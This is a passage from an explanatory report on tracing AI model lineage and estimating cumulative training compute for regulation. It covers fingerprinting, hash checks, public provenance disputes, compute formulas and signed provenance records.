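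With 50 independent models for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%. At that error rate, screening the 441,895 text-generation models that Ritch counted on Hugging Face could produce nearly 9,000 false positives, and lowering the rate to one in a million would take about a million comparison models. The test is therefore suited to a dispute over one suspected model rather than a search across many. It also assumes that the suspected model was trained in the same way as the comparison models and that the investigator has some of the questions used to train it.

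For mixture-of-experts models, *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) looks for traces of how the teacher divides tokens among its experts. It reports 100% accuracy in a trial with R1 as the teacher and small OLMoE models as students, but the investigators had to train stand-ins for both teacher and students. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method for picking the teacher from a list, which requires the student's weights but not the teacher's.

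A watermark can create the link between teacher and student that distillation normally lacks. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes how training on watermarked text pushes a student's weights slightly in a direction set by the teacher's secret key. An investigator with the student's weights could still detect this shift after further training had made the watermark undetectable in the student's text. But people who run an open model on their own computers can usually switch off a watermark that the software adds during generation.

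### What account logs can show

In February 2026, Anthropic and Google both reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation of their models, according to Chen and Du. The companies can look for distillation without examining the models trained on their outputs. Rawat and colleagues describe detecting it from details of the requests, IP addresses that match, and other signs of shared infrastructure.

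Such logs can connect a large set of queries to particular accounts, and perhaps to a company. They should also contain the number of tokens the teacher generated, the D needed to estimate the compute used for generation. But the logs don't record what the customer did with the answers. To connect the queries to a released model, someone still has to test the model, and Chen and Du's test does this with the logged questions.

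Anyone can download M and generate 200 billion tokens on their own hardware without opening an account, so M's maker has no logs to search. If someone rents a copy from a hosting company instead, that company may have records, but a regulator would have to know which company to ask.

### Tracing declared dependencies

Developers often disclose which models their own models learned from, in papers, dataset descriptions or code. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that uses an AI agent to find these disclosures and trace a model's lineage. If a model's paper names a dataset, the agent looks for the models that generated or filtered the dataset, then for the models used to build those. It keeps a link only if it can cite a source, and a second AI model checks the citation.

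ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies for four well-documented releases (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3). The best general-purpose AI system given the same task found 314. Some chains of dependencies were eight steps long, and the models' developers had not known about some of the dependencies. According to the DR Tulu paper, for example, OpenAI models generated the model's training data, but an appendix mentions data from another tool, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.

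In a wider count of 1,654 dependencies, 350 involved using a model or dataset to generate, filter or otherwise process training data. Only 28 were links between weights, such as fine-tunes and merges. The number of links doesn't measure compute, but a lineage graph built from weights alone would miss most of the ways these models depend on others.

Deciding which of the 350 should count would be hard. SmolLM3's training data includes web pages about mathematics that were selected by a small classifier trained on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama wrote none of the pages, but under Aguirre's recursive count, its training compute would still belong in SmolLM3's total, because that training is causally upstream. Under the EU guidelines, it probably wouldn't, since they exclude both distillation teachers and auxiliary models. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen models directly helped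 to shape 167 later models and datasets, and Llama models 157. If every such link added the full compute of the earlier model, a large share of new models would have totals that include the compute of the same few families.

ModSleuth's graphs describe each dependency but not its compute, so someone would still have to find the number of tokens the teacher generated and the teacher's own total compute. The graphs also contain only what developers have disclosed. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies because its developer published little. A compute total based on such a graph would be too low.

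## Re-uploaded copies and undeclared derivatives

When a developer discloses nothing about where a model came from, which check can reveal its parent depends on what the developer changed and whether the weights are public.

| What someone has released | Check that can identify the parent | Training compute added |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy under a new name | file hash | none |
| Copy in another file format or precision | comparison of the weights after conversion | none |
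| Light fine-tune with no parent named | weight fingerprint | usually little |
| Product that people can use only through an interface | tests of its outputs | unknown |

Copies add no compute, but an unrecognised copy can make other models' totals too low. Suppose someone re-uploads B as B2 without mentioning B, and several people then fine-tune B2 and correctly label it as the parent. Anyone who follows the labels will stop at B2, treat it as a root model of unknown compute, and leave 7.68 × 10²³ FLOP out of the total for each of its derivatives.

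### Why a file hash stops matching after conversion

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Identical files always produce the same string, and with a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, different files in practice never do. A regulator can therefore compare the hashes of any number of models with essentially no false matches, which is not true of similarity scores.

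Changing a single byte produces a different hash, and converting a model changes far more than one byte. If R's developer stores each weight in two bytes, R takes up about 16 GB. Storing the same values in four bytes each takes 32 GB, and the hashes no longer match. Dividing the same weights among a different number of files also changes the hashes.

*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) hashes each table of weights separately. These hashes still match if someone has only repacked the files or edited their headers. If the precision has changed, an investigator first has to convert both models to the same number format. Converting weights from two bytes to four and back restores the original values exactly, so the hashes match again. Quantization rounds the weights irreversibly, so the investigator has to measure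 how close the two models' weights are instead.

One such measure is bit distance, the average number of bits that differ between corresponding weights. Related models differ mostly in the last bits of each weight, which have the least effect on its value. With a threshold of 4 bits out of 16, Wang and colleagues correctly judged whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time. That is accurate enough for a storage system, where a mistake only wastes some space, but not for accusing a developer of releasing an undeclared derivative.

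Bit distance also requires both models to have the same number format, so it can't directly compare a quantized copy with its original. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA avoids this limit for GGUF, a common format for quantized models. GGUF packs a fixed number of weights into each block of bytes, so the program can work out which blocks contain the weights it needs to sample. It downloads those blocks and converts them back to ordinary numbers, which approximate the original weights. Converting a Llama-type model to GGUF also reorders some of its attention matrices, so the program has to reverse the reordering to avoid comparing the wrong weights.

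modelDNA matched a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 to its original by comparing the overall direction of their weights. After reading 149 MB of a 4.4 GB file, it found a similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model. Rounding had moved each weight only slightly, so it hardly affected their overall direction.

A high similarity score identifies the parent more reliably than the kind of change. modelDNA wrongly labeled a Nous Research fine-tune of Llama 2 as a quantized copy. The fine-tune had a similarity of 0.9998 to its parent and a different number format. The tool can also make the opposite mistake at 4 bits or fewer, labeling a quantized copy as a fine-tune with a note that it may be only a copy. Either mistake would usually have little effect on a compute total, because the tool still identifies the right parent and a light fine-tune adds very little compute.

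### Duplicate files on Hugging Face

Wang and colleagues compared hashes for 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face in early 2025 and found that 1.18 million, or 21%, were exact duplicates. A third of the site's repositories, the folders in which people publish models, contained at least one file with a duplicate.

This doesn't mean that a third of the models were copies, because different models can share a tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) or a configuration file. The duplicates made up only 8% of the storage, so they averaged about 0.8 GB, compared with 2.1 GB for all files. In a sample of 1,742 language-model repositories, removing duplicate files saved just under 4% of the space. Wang and colleagues saw many unmodified copies of popular base models such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but don't give a number.

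Hugging Face already compares file hashes to avoid storing the same file twice. It could therefore recognise most exact copies without new research, including those whose uploaders don't name a parent model.

Storage systems could also help to find altered copies. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the space needed for 2,890 models by 70.5%, largely by storing many tables of weights as differences from similar tables in other models. Choosing those tables requires a search for close relatives, which is also the first step in tracing lineage. But the most similar table is not always in the parent. For five variants of Qwen2.5-3B, comparing each with the pretrained base saved 29% of the space, while choosing the closest model for each saved 47%. An index built for storage would suggest which models are related, but an investigator would still have to work out which came from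 which.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

Disputes over a model's origin have tested these methods in public. In 2024, three people announced Llama3-V, a model for images and text that they said anyone could train for under $500. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, several people noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University, and a GitHub user called pzc163 described the similarities in detail. China Daily (2024) dates the announcement to 29 May and ModelBest's confirmation to 2 June.

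ModelBest's best evidence was an output test. Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, ancient Chinese texts written on strips of bamboo, and it made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. In Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, a member of the Tsinghua team explains that the team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data. Training on the same web pages therefore couldn't explain why the two models' outputs matched.

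The shared mistakes could still have come from training on MiniCPM's outputs, so comparing the weights was also useful. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, a weaker source, reports that the differences between the two models' weights looked like random noise centred on zero. If so, someone may have added noise to a copy, which takes almost no compute.

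Two of the three developers apologised. They admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post. BestHub quotes them as saying they couldn't reach the third.

### Pangu Pro and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE depended much more on a single statistic. Huawei released the model on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper in which Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of building Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Their correlation of 0.927 is an average over four types of attention matrix, with individual values from 0.867 to 0.973. The feed-forward layers also had similar curves. Zhang (2025) mentions a further clue, a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

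Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said that it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That could explain the copyright line, which is evidence of copied code rather than copied weights.

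The correlation is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Even in Yoon and colleagues' data, some pairs of Qwen models reached 0.9, and Chen and colleagues later found scores above 0.927 among independently trained models. HonestAGI's analysis also disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. It therefore remains unclear whether Pangu descends from Qwen.

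### Solar Open and GLM

On 1 January 2026, the chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI claimed that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar in a South Korean government project that required companies to train their models from scratch. The dispute ended within a week because Upstage showed its training records and the chief executive published a correction.

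The claim relied on the models' LayerNorm weights, small lists of scaling factors in each layer. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* puts the similarity at 96.8% in certain sections. Upstage replied the next day by showing its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government at a public session, according to Digital Today. Checkpoints are good evidence because a derivative would already resemble its parent at an early checkpoint, unlike a model trained from scratch.

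Upstage also called the similarity a statistical illusion, and Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* largely agrees. Scaling factors are mostly positive, so even lists from unrelated models have a high cosine similarity. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), which have a similarity of −1.

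| Pair | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3, a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comparison with Phi would have shown the problem before anyone made an accusation. Sionic AI also points out that LayerNorm weights are less than 0.0002% of the model and can't settle whether it is a derivative. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification.

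### Names left in files and server responses

In several cases from 2026, outsiders identified a model's origin from a name or number that its developer had left visible. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on the worldwide use of Chinese open models, describes three of these cases.

On 17 March, the Japanese company Rakuten presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as the largest high-performance model in Japan. Within hours, developers saw that its configuration file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3". On 2 September, the Saudi company HUMAIN released HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that it had almost the same name as MiniMax M3 and the same number of parameters (428 billion in total, 23 billion active). The person who had announced it then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model.

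Such clues are quick to find but can mislead. The model type in a configuration file identifies a design, and a developer can train new weights in an existing design. Huxiu gives the example of Thinking Machines, whose Inkling model takes part of its architecture from DeepSeek-V3. It also lists India's Sarvam AI among the companies that built on DeepSeek, but Sarvam said it had trained from scratch, and the article's only evidence is that Sarvam used similar techniques. Comparing weights could show whether a developer reused another model's weights or only its design.

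The third case is Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which customers can use only through Cursor's software. Outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't calculate a fingerprint, and output tests don't reliably distinguish a derivative from a model with similar training data. But according to Huxiu, developers found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a response from Cursor's servers. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, discussed the base model on 20 March, so if "0317" is a date, the base became public at most three days after Cursor made that version. Cursor could easily have removed the identifier, so a regulator can't count on finding one.

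Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and describes continued pretraining, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Dataconomy, a Cursor co-founder called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the announcement.

### What the disputes revealed about compute

In these cases, the accusers were looking for a parent model, and the available compute figures came from the developers. Robinson made clear in a post quoted by Dataconomy that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute, so Cursor added about three times as much as it inherited. He did not give the amount in FLOP.

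Yoon and colleagues repeat Huawei's claim about the number of tokens used to train Pangu, but they give it as 13 trillion in one place and 15 trillion in another. Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether to add the compute used to train Qwen. Huxiu gives no figure for the further training of HUMAIN M3 or Rakuten AI 3.0.

Open disclosure made the calculation much easier for Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, whose name includes its base family. According to Huxiu, Alibaba says the Singapore team trained Qwen3-32B on more than 100 billion further tokens. By the 6PD estimate, this took at least 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. Upstage's model card for a later model, *Solar Open 2*, gives about 12 trillion pretraining tokens and 2 million GPU hours. With 15 billion parameters active for each token, the pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

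### What a missing label means

Leaving out the parent label is usually legal. The field is optional on Hugging Face, and the AI Act does not impose provider duties on someone who only lightly fine-tunes a model. But DeepSeek's MIT licence, which lets people modify and sell its models, requires them to keep the copyright notice. Naming DeepSeek in the parent field does not meet that requirement. Huxiu reports that Rakuten replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own Apache 2.0 licence, then added a notice crediting DeepSeek after developers exposed the omission.

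A company that does not name the parent model may still have permission to use it. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

Nobody has measured how often people omit a model's parent on purpose, but carelessness is probably the usual reason. In March 2026, Lan and colleagues found that lineage information was missing for 54% of Hugging Face models in the top fifth by downloads, and for more than 88% of those below the 40th percentile. People have little reason to hide the parent of a model that hardly anyone downloads. Lan and colleagues add that users often copy metadata from other repositories, so wrong labels may also be due to carelessness.

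Developers are more tempted to conceal a parent model when their own model's origin is part of its appeal or a condition of its funding. HUMAIN advertised a national model, Rakuten's model was part of a government-backed programme, and Upstage could have lost its place in the Korean project if the accusation had been true. A cumulative-compute rule would add another motive, because leaving out a parent makes the total look smaller.

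These cases also came to light because the developers made ambitious claims under their own names. An anonymous account that uploads an unlabelled model without publicity attracts no such scrutiny. Even if a fingerprint test showed that the model came from R, a regulator could add only R's compute to the total. It might have no way to ask the uploader how much training came afterwards.

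## Estimating how much compute a modification used

Knowing that B came from R isn't enough to calculate B's total compute, because the lineage doesn't show how much compute B's maker added. The maker is the best source for that figure. If the maker publishes nothing, an outsider can sometimes set an upper limit, but attempts to work out the figure from the weights have had little success.

### What developers publish

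Few large developers of open models publish their training compute, but most publish enough for a rough calculation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an assessment of how much AI companies disclose, covers 13 companies, five of which release the weights of their flagship model. Of those five, only IBM discloses the compute of the final training run. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclose the size of their training data, and anyone can read the parameter count off an open model, so 6PD gives an estimate for them. That estimate will be too low if the developer trained on some of the data more than once.

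According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's web summary of the results, developers of open models score better overall than developers of closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are all in the bottom half. Developers also disclose least about the models that probably took the most compute, so compute figures are most likely to be missing for the models nearest a threshold.

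The index doesn't cover the many people who modify these companies' models, and there is less evidence about them. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues used software to search the model cards, papers and code pages of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for signs of the chips that trained them. They found none for more than 40% of the models. Even a mention of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, counted as a sign, though it identifies only the chips' maker, not their number or how long they ran. Probably well below 60% of the models therefore have enough information for an estimate from hardware. No one appears to have counted how many derivatives come with a token count.

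### One fine-tune, two estimates

The European Commission accepts estimates from hardware use as well as from 6PD. The formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed they reached on average.

*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025), a study of training on long texts, gives enough detail to use both methods. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B for 240 steps of about 4 million tokens each, which took about 30 hours on eight NVIDIA A100 chips. They don't give the utilisation, so the table uses the Commission's assumptions for an A100, which are a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%.

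| | From tokens | From hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 8 billion parameters, 960 million tokens | 8 chips, 108,000 seconds, 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 50% |
| Calculation | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (9.6 × 10⁸) | 8 × 108,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 |
| Result | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The hardware figure is 2.8 times the other, a much bigger gap than the average factor of 1.4 that Erben and colleagues found.

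Part of the gap exists because the 6PD formula leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the earlier ones in the same text. That compute grows with the length of the text, and here each text had about 32,000 tokens. Including it raises the estimate by roughly half, to about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, for a model with Llama's 32 layers and width of 4,096.

The Commission's guidelines cover this problem in a footnote that seems to contain an error. The footnote treats 6PD as safe to use if a model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Here, that compares 8 billion with about 2,700, a test that practically any language model would pass. Kaplan and others, in the scaling laws paper the footnote cites, instead compare the model's width with a twelfth of the token count. Llama's width is only about 1.5 times that number, so the extra computation is too large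 to ignore.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the assumed utilisation. If 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is right, the chips ran at about 27% of their peak speed, which is plausible for a small research team. The hours may also include recomputation done to save memory, which the Commission does not count.

The gap hardly matters for this model, because both figures are below 0.02% of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. It would matter for a larger modification, such as one that used 15% of the original compute. An estimate 2.8 times too high would put that modification at 42%, above the one-third criterion.

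Some of the work in the study is also hard to assign. One version of the method first ran a frozen model over the whole dataset to compute scores that set each token's weight, which took about 17 more hours. The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models but doesn't make clear whether running them counts. Because the researchers could reuse the scores in other runs, a strict count would have to divide those 17 hours among several models.

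### Adapters

Training a LoRA adapter takes about 4PD of compute instead of 6PD, because there is no need to compute updates for the frozen weights. The rest of the backward pass is still necessary, since the error signal must pass through the frozen weights to reach adapters in earlier layers.

The European Commission's guidelines don't give a formula for adapters. Someone who fine-tuned R with an adapter on 100 million tokens and estimated the compute with 6PD would report 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the true figure is about 3.2 × 10¹⁸. The error is a third of the reported estimate, just outside the 30% that the Commission allows. A regulator probably wouldn't object to an overestimate, but the modifier might if it put them over a threshold. Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits, as the popular QLoRA method does, doesn't reduce the figure further, because the Commission counts every operation equally,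 whatever its precision.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model typically writes several attempts at each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Any dataset the developer publishes may contain only the problems or only the best attempts, so its size is a poor guide to the compute used.

Suppose a developer generates k attempts of equal length for each one it keeps, and trains only on those it keeps. For each token in the final data, generation takes 2kP operations and training takes 6P, so the total is (2k + 6)P. With three attempts, generation takes as much compute as training. With 16, the total is 38P per token, so applying 6PD to the final data would count less than a sixth of the compute.

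The error is far larger if an outsider sees only the problems. For example, a developer might use 100,000 problems of 200 tokens each, with 16 attempts of 5,000 tokens per problem. The problems contain 20 million tokens and the attempts contain 8 billion. If the developer trains on every attempt, applying 6PD to the problems alone underestimates the compute by a factor of more than 500.

The hardware method counts the compute used for generation but tends to overestimate it. A chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so it reaches a smaller share of its peak speed than in training. If the chips ran at 10% of peak speed and the estimate assumes 50%, the result is five times the true figure. Developers can avoid both errors by logging the tokens they generate separately from the tokens they train on.

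It is also unclear whether the compute used to generate attempts counts under the one-third criterion. The cumulative total presumably includes it, as it includes compute for other private synthetic data. But below the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission uses its narrower definition of training compute. If that definition excludes generating attempts, a developer who kept one attempt in 16 could omit 84% of the compute.

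Few public figures exist for large post-training runs on open models. The best known are for DeepSeek's R1, whose later training took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining, and Cursor's Composer 2, whose later training took about three times as much. IBM published costs instead. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, it estimated that Granite 3 8B cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run and another $2 million for post-training and related experiments. IBM doesn't separate out the experiments, many of which the Commission would let it leave out of the count. But if cost is a fair guide to compute and more than a third of that second $2 million paid for the training itself, an outsider who did the same work on IBM's base model would exceed the one-third criterion and use far more compute than a typical fine-tune takes.

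### An upper limit from dates and hardware

When a modifier publishes nothing, dates can still help bound how much compute it used. Outsiders normally can't start work on R before its release, so B's maker had at most the time between R's release and B's upload. If that was 90 days, eight A100s running continuously at 50% of peak speed could have performed 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.3% of R's compute. Using a third of R's compute in the same period would take about 206 A100s, or 62 of the newer H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, the H100s would cost about $270,000.

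A regulator could use such a calculation to rule out most hobbyists without asking them anything. It works less well for companies, which may have thousands of chips, and for anonymous accounts, which may belong to companies. The time limit also weakens as a root model gets older. Two years after R's release, eight H100s would have had enough time, although using them would cost the same. The limit applies only to the step between two known models, and that step may include the work of several people if someone in between never published their model.

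### Recovering the amount of data from the weights

*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) comes closest to estimating the amount of training from the weights alone. Salama, Kahana and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion more than 2,000 times, on sets of 1 to 1,000 images. Their program, DSiRe, summarises each layer of an adapter by its singular values and finds the most similar layer among adapters trained on a known number of images. Its estimate is the number of images that the most layers match.

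DSiRe identified the number of training images correctly 86% of the time when the options were 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and 92% of the time with five options from 1 to 1,000. Its accuracy is easy to reduce, since mirroring every image during training lowered it from 86% to 60% on the sets of up to 50 images.

DSiRe estimates the number of distinct training examples, whereas the D in 6PD includes every repeat, so even a perfect version would not measure compute. Salama and colleagues varied the number of images but otherwise used a fixed recipe, normally with 1,200 training steps. A model trained repeatedly on one image therefore took about as much compute as one trained on 50 different images. The method also requires comparison adapters made with a similar recipe, and nobody appears to have extended it to language models trained on billions of tokens.

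### Why distance moved is a poor measure of compute

A simpler method is to measure how far a model's weights have moved from its parent's and treat a larger distance as more compute, but this is only partly reliable. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, the seven instruction-tuned models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to their base models. Three specialist models for mathematics and code, whose developers had trained them on far more data, had similarities of 0.20 to 0.60. But the LLaMA descendants that Zeng and colleagues measured all stayed above 0.995, although some developers had continued pretraining theirs in Chinese.

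The distance a model's weights move is only loosely related to compute because it depends heavily on training settings. Most language-model developers use a training algorithm from the Adam family, which limits how far each weight moves in one step mainly through the learning rate setting. Doubling the learning rate can nearly double the distance without any extra compute. Using four times as many tokens per step quadruples the compute but may hardly change the distance. Steps in unrelated directions also partly cancel out, so 100 of them move the weights only ten times as far as one. In Salama and colleagues' experiments, the weights even moved further when the model was trained on fewer images, probably because it overfitted a small set faster.

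Merging moves a model's weights a long way with almost no compute. Suppose again that A is 1 unit from R and B is 10 units from R in an unrelated direction. An equal average of A and B is about 5 units from A and takes 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to make, whereas B's maker used 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to move 10 units from R. Adding random noise takes similarly little compute. In one test in *Rank Measures*, noise of the same size as a real post-training update cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%.

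Reinforcement learning can do the opposite and use a lot of compute while changing few weights. Mukherjee and others reported in 2025 that it leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. Some of this may come from the way developers store weights. The common bf16 format keeps only eight significant bits, so a weight of 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.00012, and rounding erases a training step that would change it by 0.00002. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports that 77% to 98% of weights never changed in its first runs, which stored them in bf16, while almost all weights changed in later runs with a more precise format. The share of unchanged weights can therefore depend more on the number format than on the amount of training.

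An investigator also has to compare a model with the right version of its parent. The same study found that a fine-tuned OLMo 2 model with a billion parameters had a similarity of 0.00 to the main published version of its base model, but 0.995 to a checkpoint in a separate branch of the same repository. Anyone who used the main version would have mistaken a light fine-tune for a complete retraining.

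### Compute as a proxy for change

Even an exact compute figure wouldn't show how much a modification had changed a model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, looks for measures that could predict such a change. The candidates include compute, cost, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights.

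They conclude that it is hard to link any of these to behaviour without considering how the model was modified. LoRA, for example, uses less compute than full fine-tuning, and adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models with their base models and find that fine-tuning can greatly improve performance, particularly on narrow tasks, although it took less than 10% of the original compute in every case.

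Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to test whether compute or data predicts how much the most common modification methods change a model. Researchers would systematically vary the amount of modification across several models and test each model before and after. A regulator would set a threshold only if the prediction was good enough. The study doesn't propose a threshold, but such experiments could show whether the Commission's threshold of a third of the original compute is sensible.

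The study also describes measuring the change directly by scoring both models on four broad abilities and adding up the differences. Suppose the root model R scores 60 and 50 on two of them, and the last model in a chain scores 65 and 58. If the other two scores are the same, the difference is 5 + 8 = 13. When every modification moves the scores in the same direction, the differences for each step add up to the difference between the root and the last model. A regulator could then test only those two models, without knowing what happened in between.

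Pacchiardi and colleagues expect this testing to be moderately burdensome, and the regulator would still have to identify the root. The sum also counts losses the same as gains, so a model 13 points worse than R would look as different from it as a model 13 points better. If one modifier undid another's work, the difference would be zero, however much compute the two had used.

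## Signed records, registries and who would keep the account

If everyone who changed a model recorded the change when they made it, a regulator wouldn't have to reconstruct the model's history from its weights. A minimal record would list the model's parents, the resulting weights, the type of change, the training compute and the signer. It would identify models by hash, because owners can rename a model or replace the files behind its name.

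| Entry | R | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | none | hash of R's record | hashes of A's and B's records |
| Result | hash of R's weights | hash of B's weights | hash of M's weights |
| Type of change | pretraining | continued pretraining | merge |
| Training compute of this step (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²² | 0 |
| Signer | R's developer | B's maker | M's maker |

B's record points to R's record by hash, and R's record contains the hash of R's weights. If R's developer later edited the compute figure in R's record, the record's hash would change and the link from B would break, so the developer would have to publish any correction as a new record. This design also prevents the loops found among Hugging Face's parent labels, because nobody can know the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet.

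To calculate M's total, a program follows the links from M to A and B, and from both of those to R. R's record has the same hash by either route, so the program counts it only once. Adding up the compute in each record gives 7.68 × 10²³ FLOP, and nobody has to publish a running total.

Converting B to another file format changes its hashes, so whoever does it needs a new record, which would list zero compute. The student model S has no parent weights, so its record would need a separate entry for its teacher, and a regulator could count or ignore that entry.

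### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a file to a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs AI models of any format or size. The tool hashes the files in a model and signs the list of hashes. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google's model site Kaggle has also adopted the standard.

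*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes claims that a model has a certain hash from claims about how someone made it. OpenSSF's tool started with hash claims, and in September 2025 the Coalition wrote that the project aimed to support signed claims about a model's origin in future releases. The format already accepts extra fields, so adding a model's parents and compute would mainly require developers to agree on what the fields mean.

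A signature shows who made a claim, not whether it is true. B's maker could enter 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the real figure, and the signature would still be valid. The Coalition's remedy is for users to trust a signer less after a false claim. Losing trust would hurt a company like NVIDIA, but an anonymous uploader can start again with a new key. OpenSSF's tool even accepts self-signed certificates, in which signers vouch for their own identity.

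The Coalition also argues that signing protects ownership, because nobody can pass off a model as the work of a developer who signs everything it releases. But signing doesn't stop someone from downloading B, signing it as their own root model and leaving the parent entry empty. An earlier, dated record for B would expose an exact copy, but not a slightly fine-tuned one.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI version. These include a model's hash, its producers, the models its makers used for fine-tuning or distillation, and the signature of whoever wrote the document. The list also has entries for training techniques and the number of parameters, but not for training compute.

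The two main formats for such documents, SPDX and CycloneDX, don't appear to have a standard field for FLOP either. SPDX has a field for the energy used in training, *trainingEnergyConsumption*, and a free-text field for the training process, *informationAboutTraining*. A modifier could record the compute there, but a program would have trouble adding up figures written in different ways. In January, SPDX (2026) put out a release candidate of its next version for testing.

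OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, comes closer to a lineage record. Its "pedigree" field lists a model's ancestors and any known descendants. Other fields cover training hardware and energy use, with separate entries for training and fine-tuning. The format can identify an exact version of a model on Hugging Face, but the guide's example of a fine-tune gives only the parent's name, as Hugging Face's labels do.

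Energy gives a rough idea of compute. On A100 chips that draw 400 watts and run at half their peak speed, B's 4.8 × 10²² FLOP would take roughly 35,000 kWh, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the chips drew the same power but ran at a quarter of their peak speed, the same energy would yield half as much compute. A direct FLOP figure would be better. CycloneDX lets organisations define custom properties, so a regulator could specify one for FLOP without waiting for a new version of the format.

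### Recording the training as it happens

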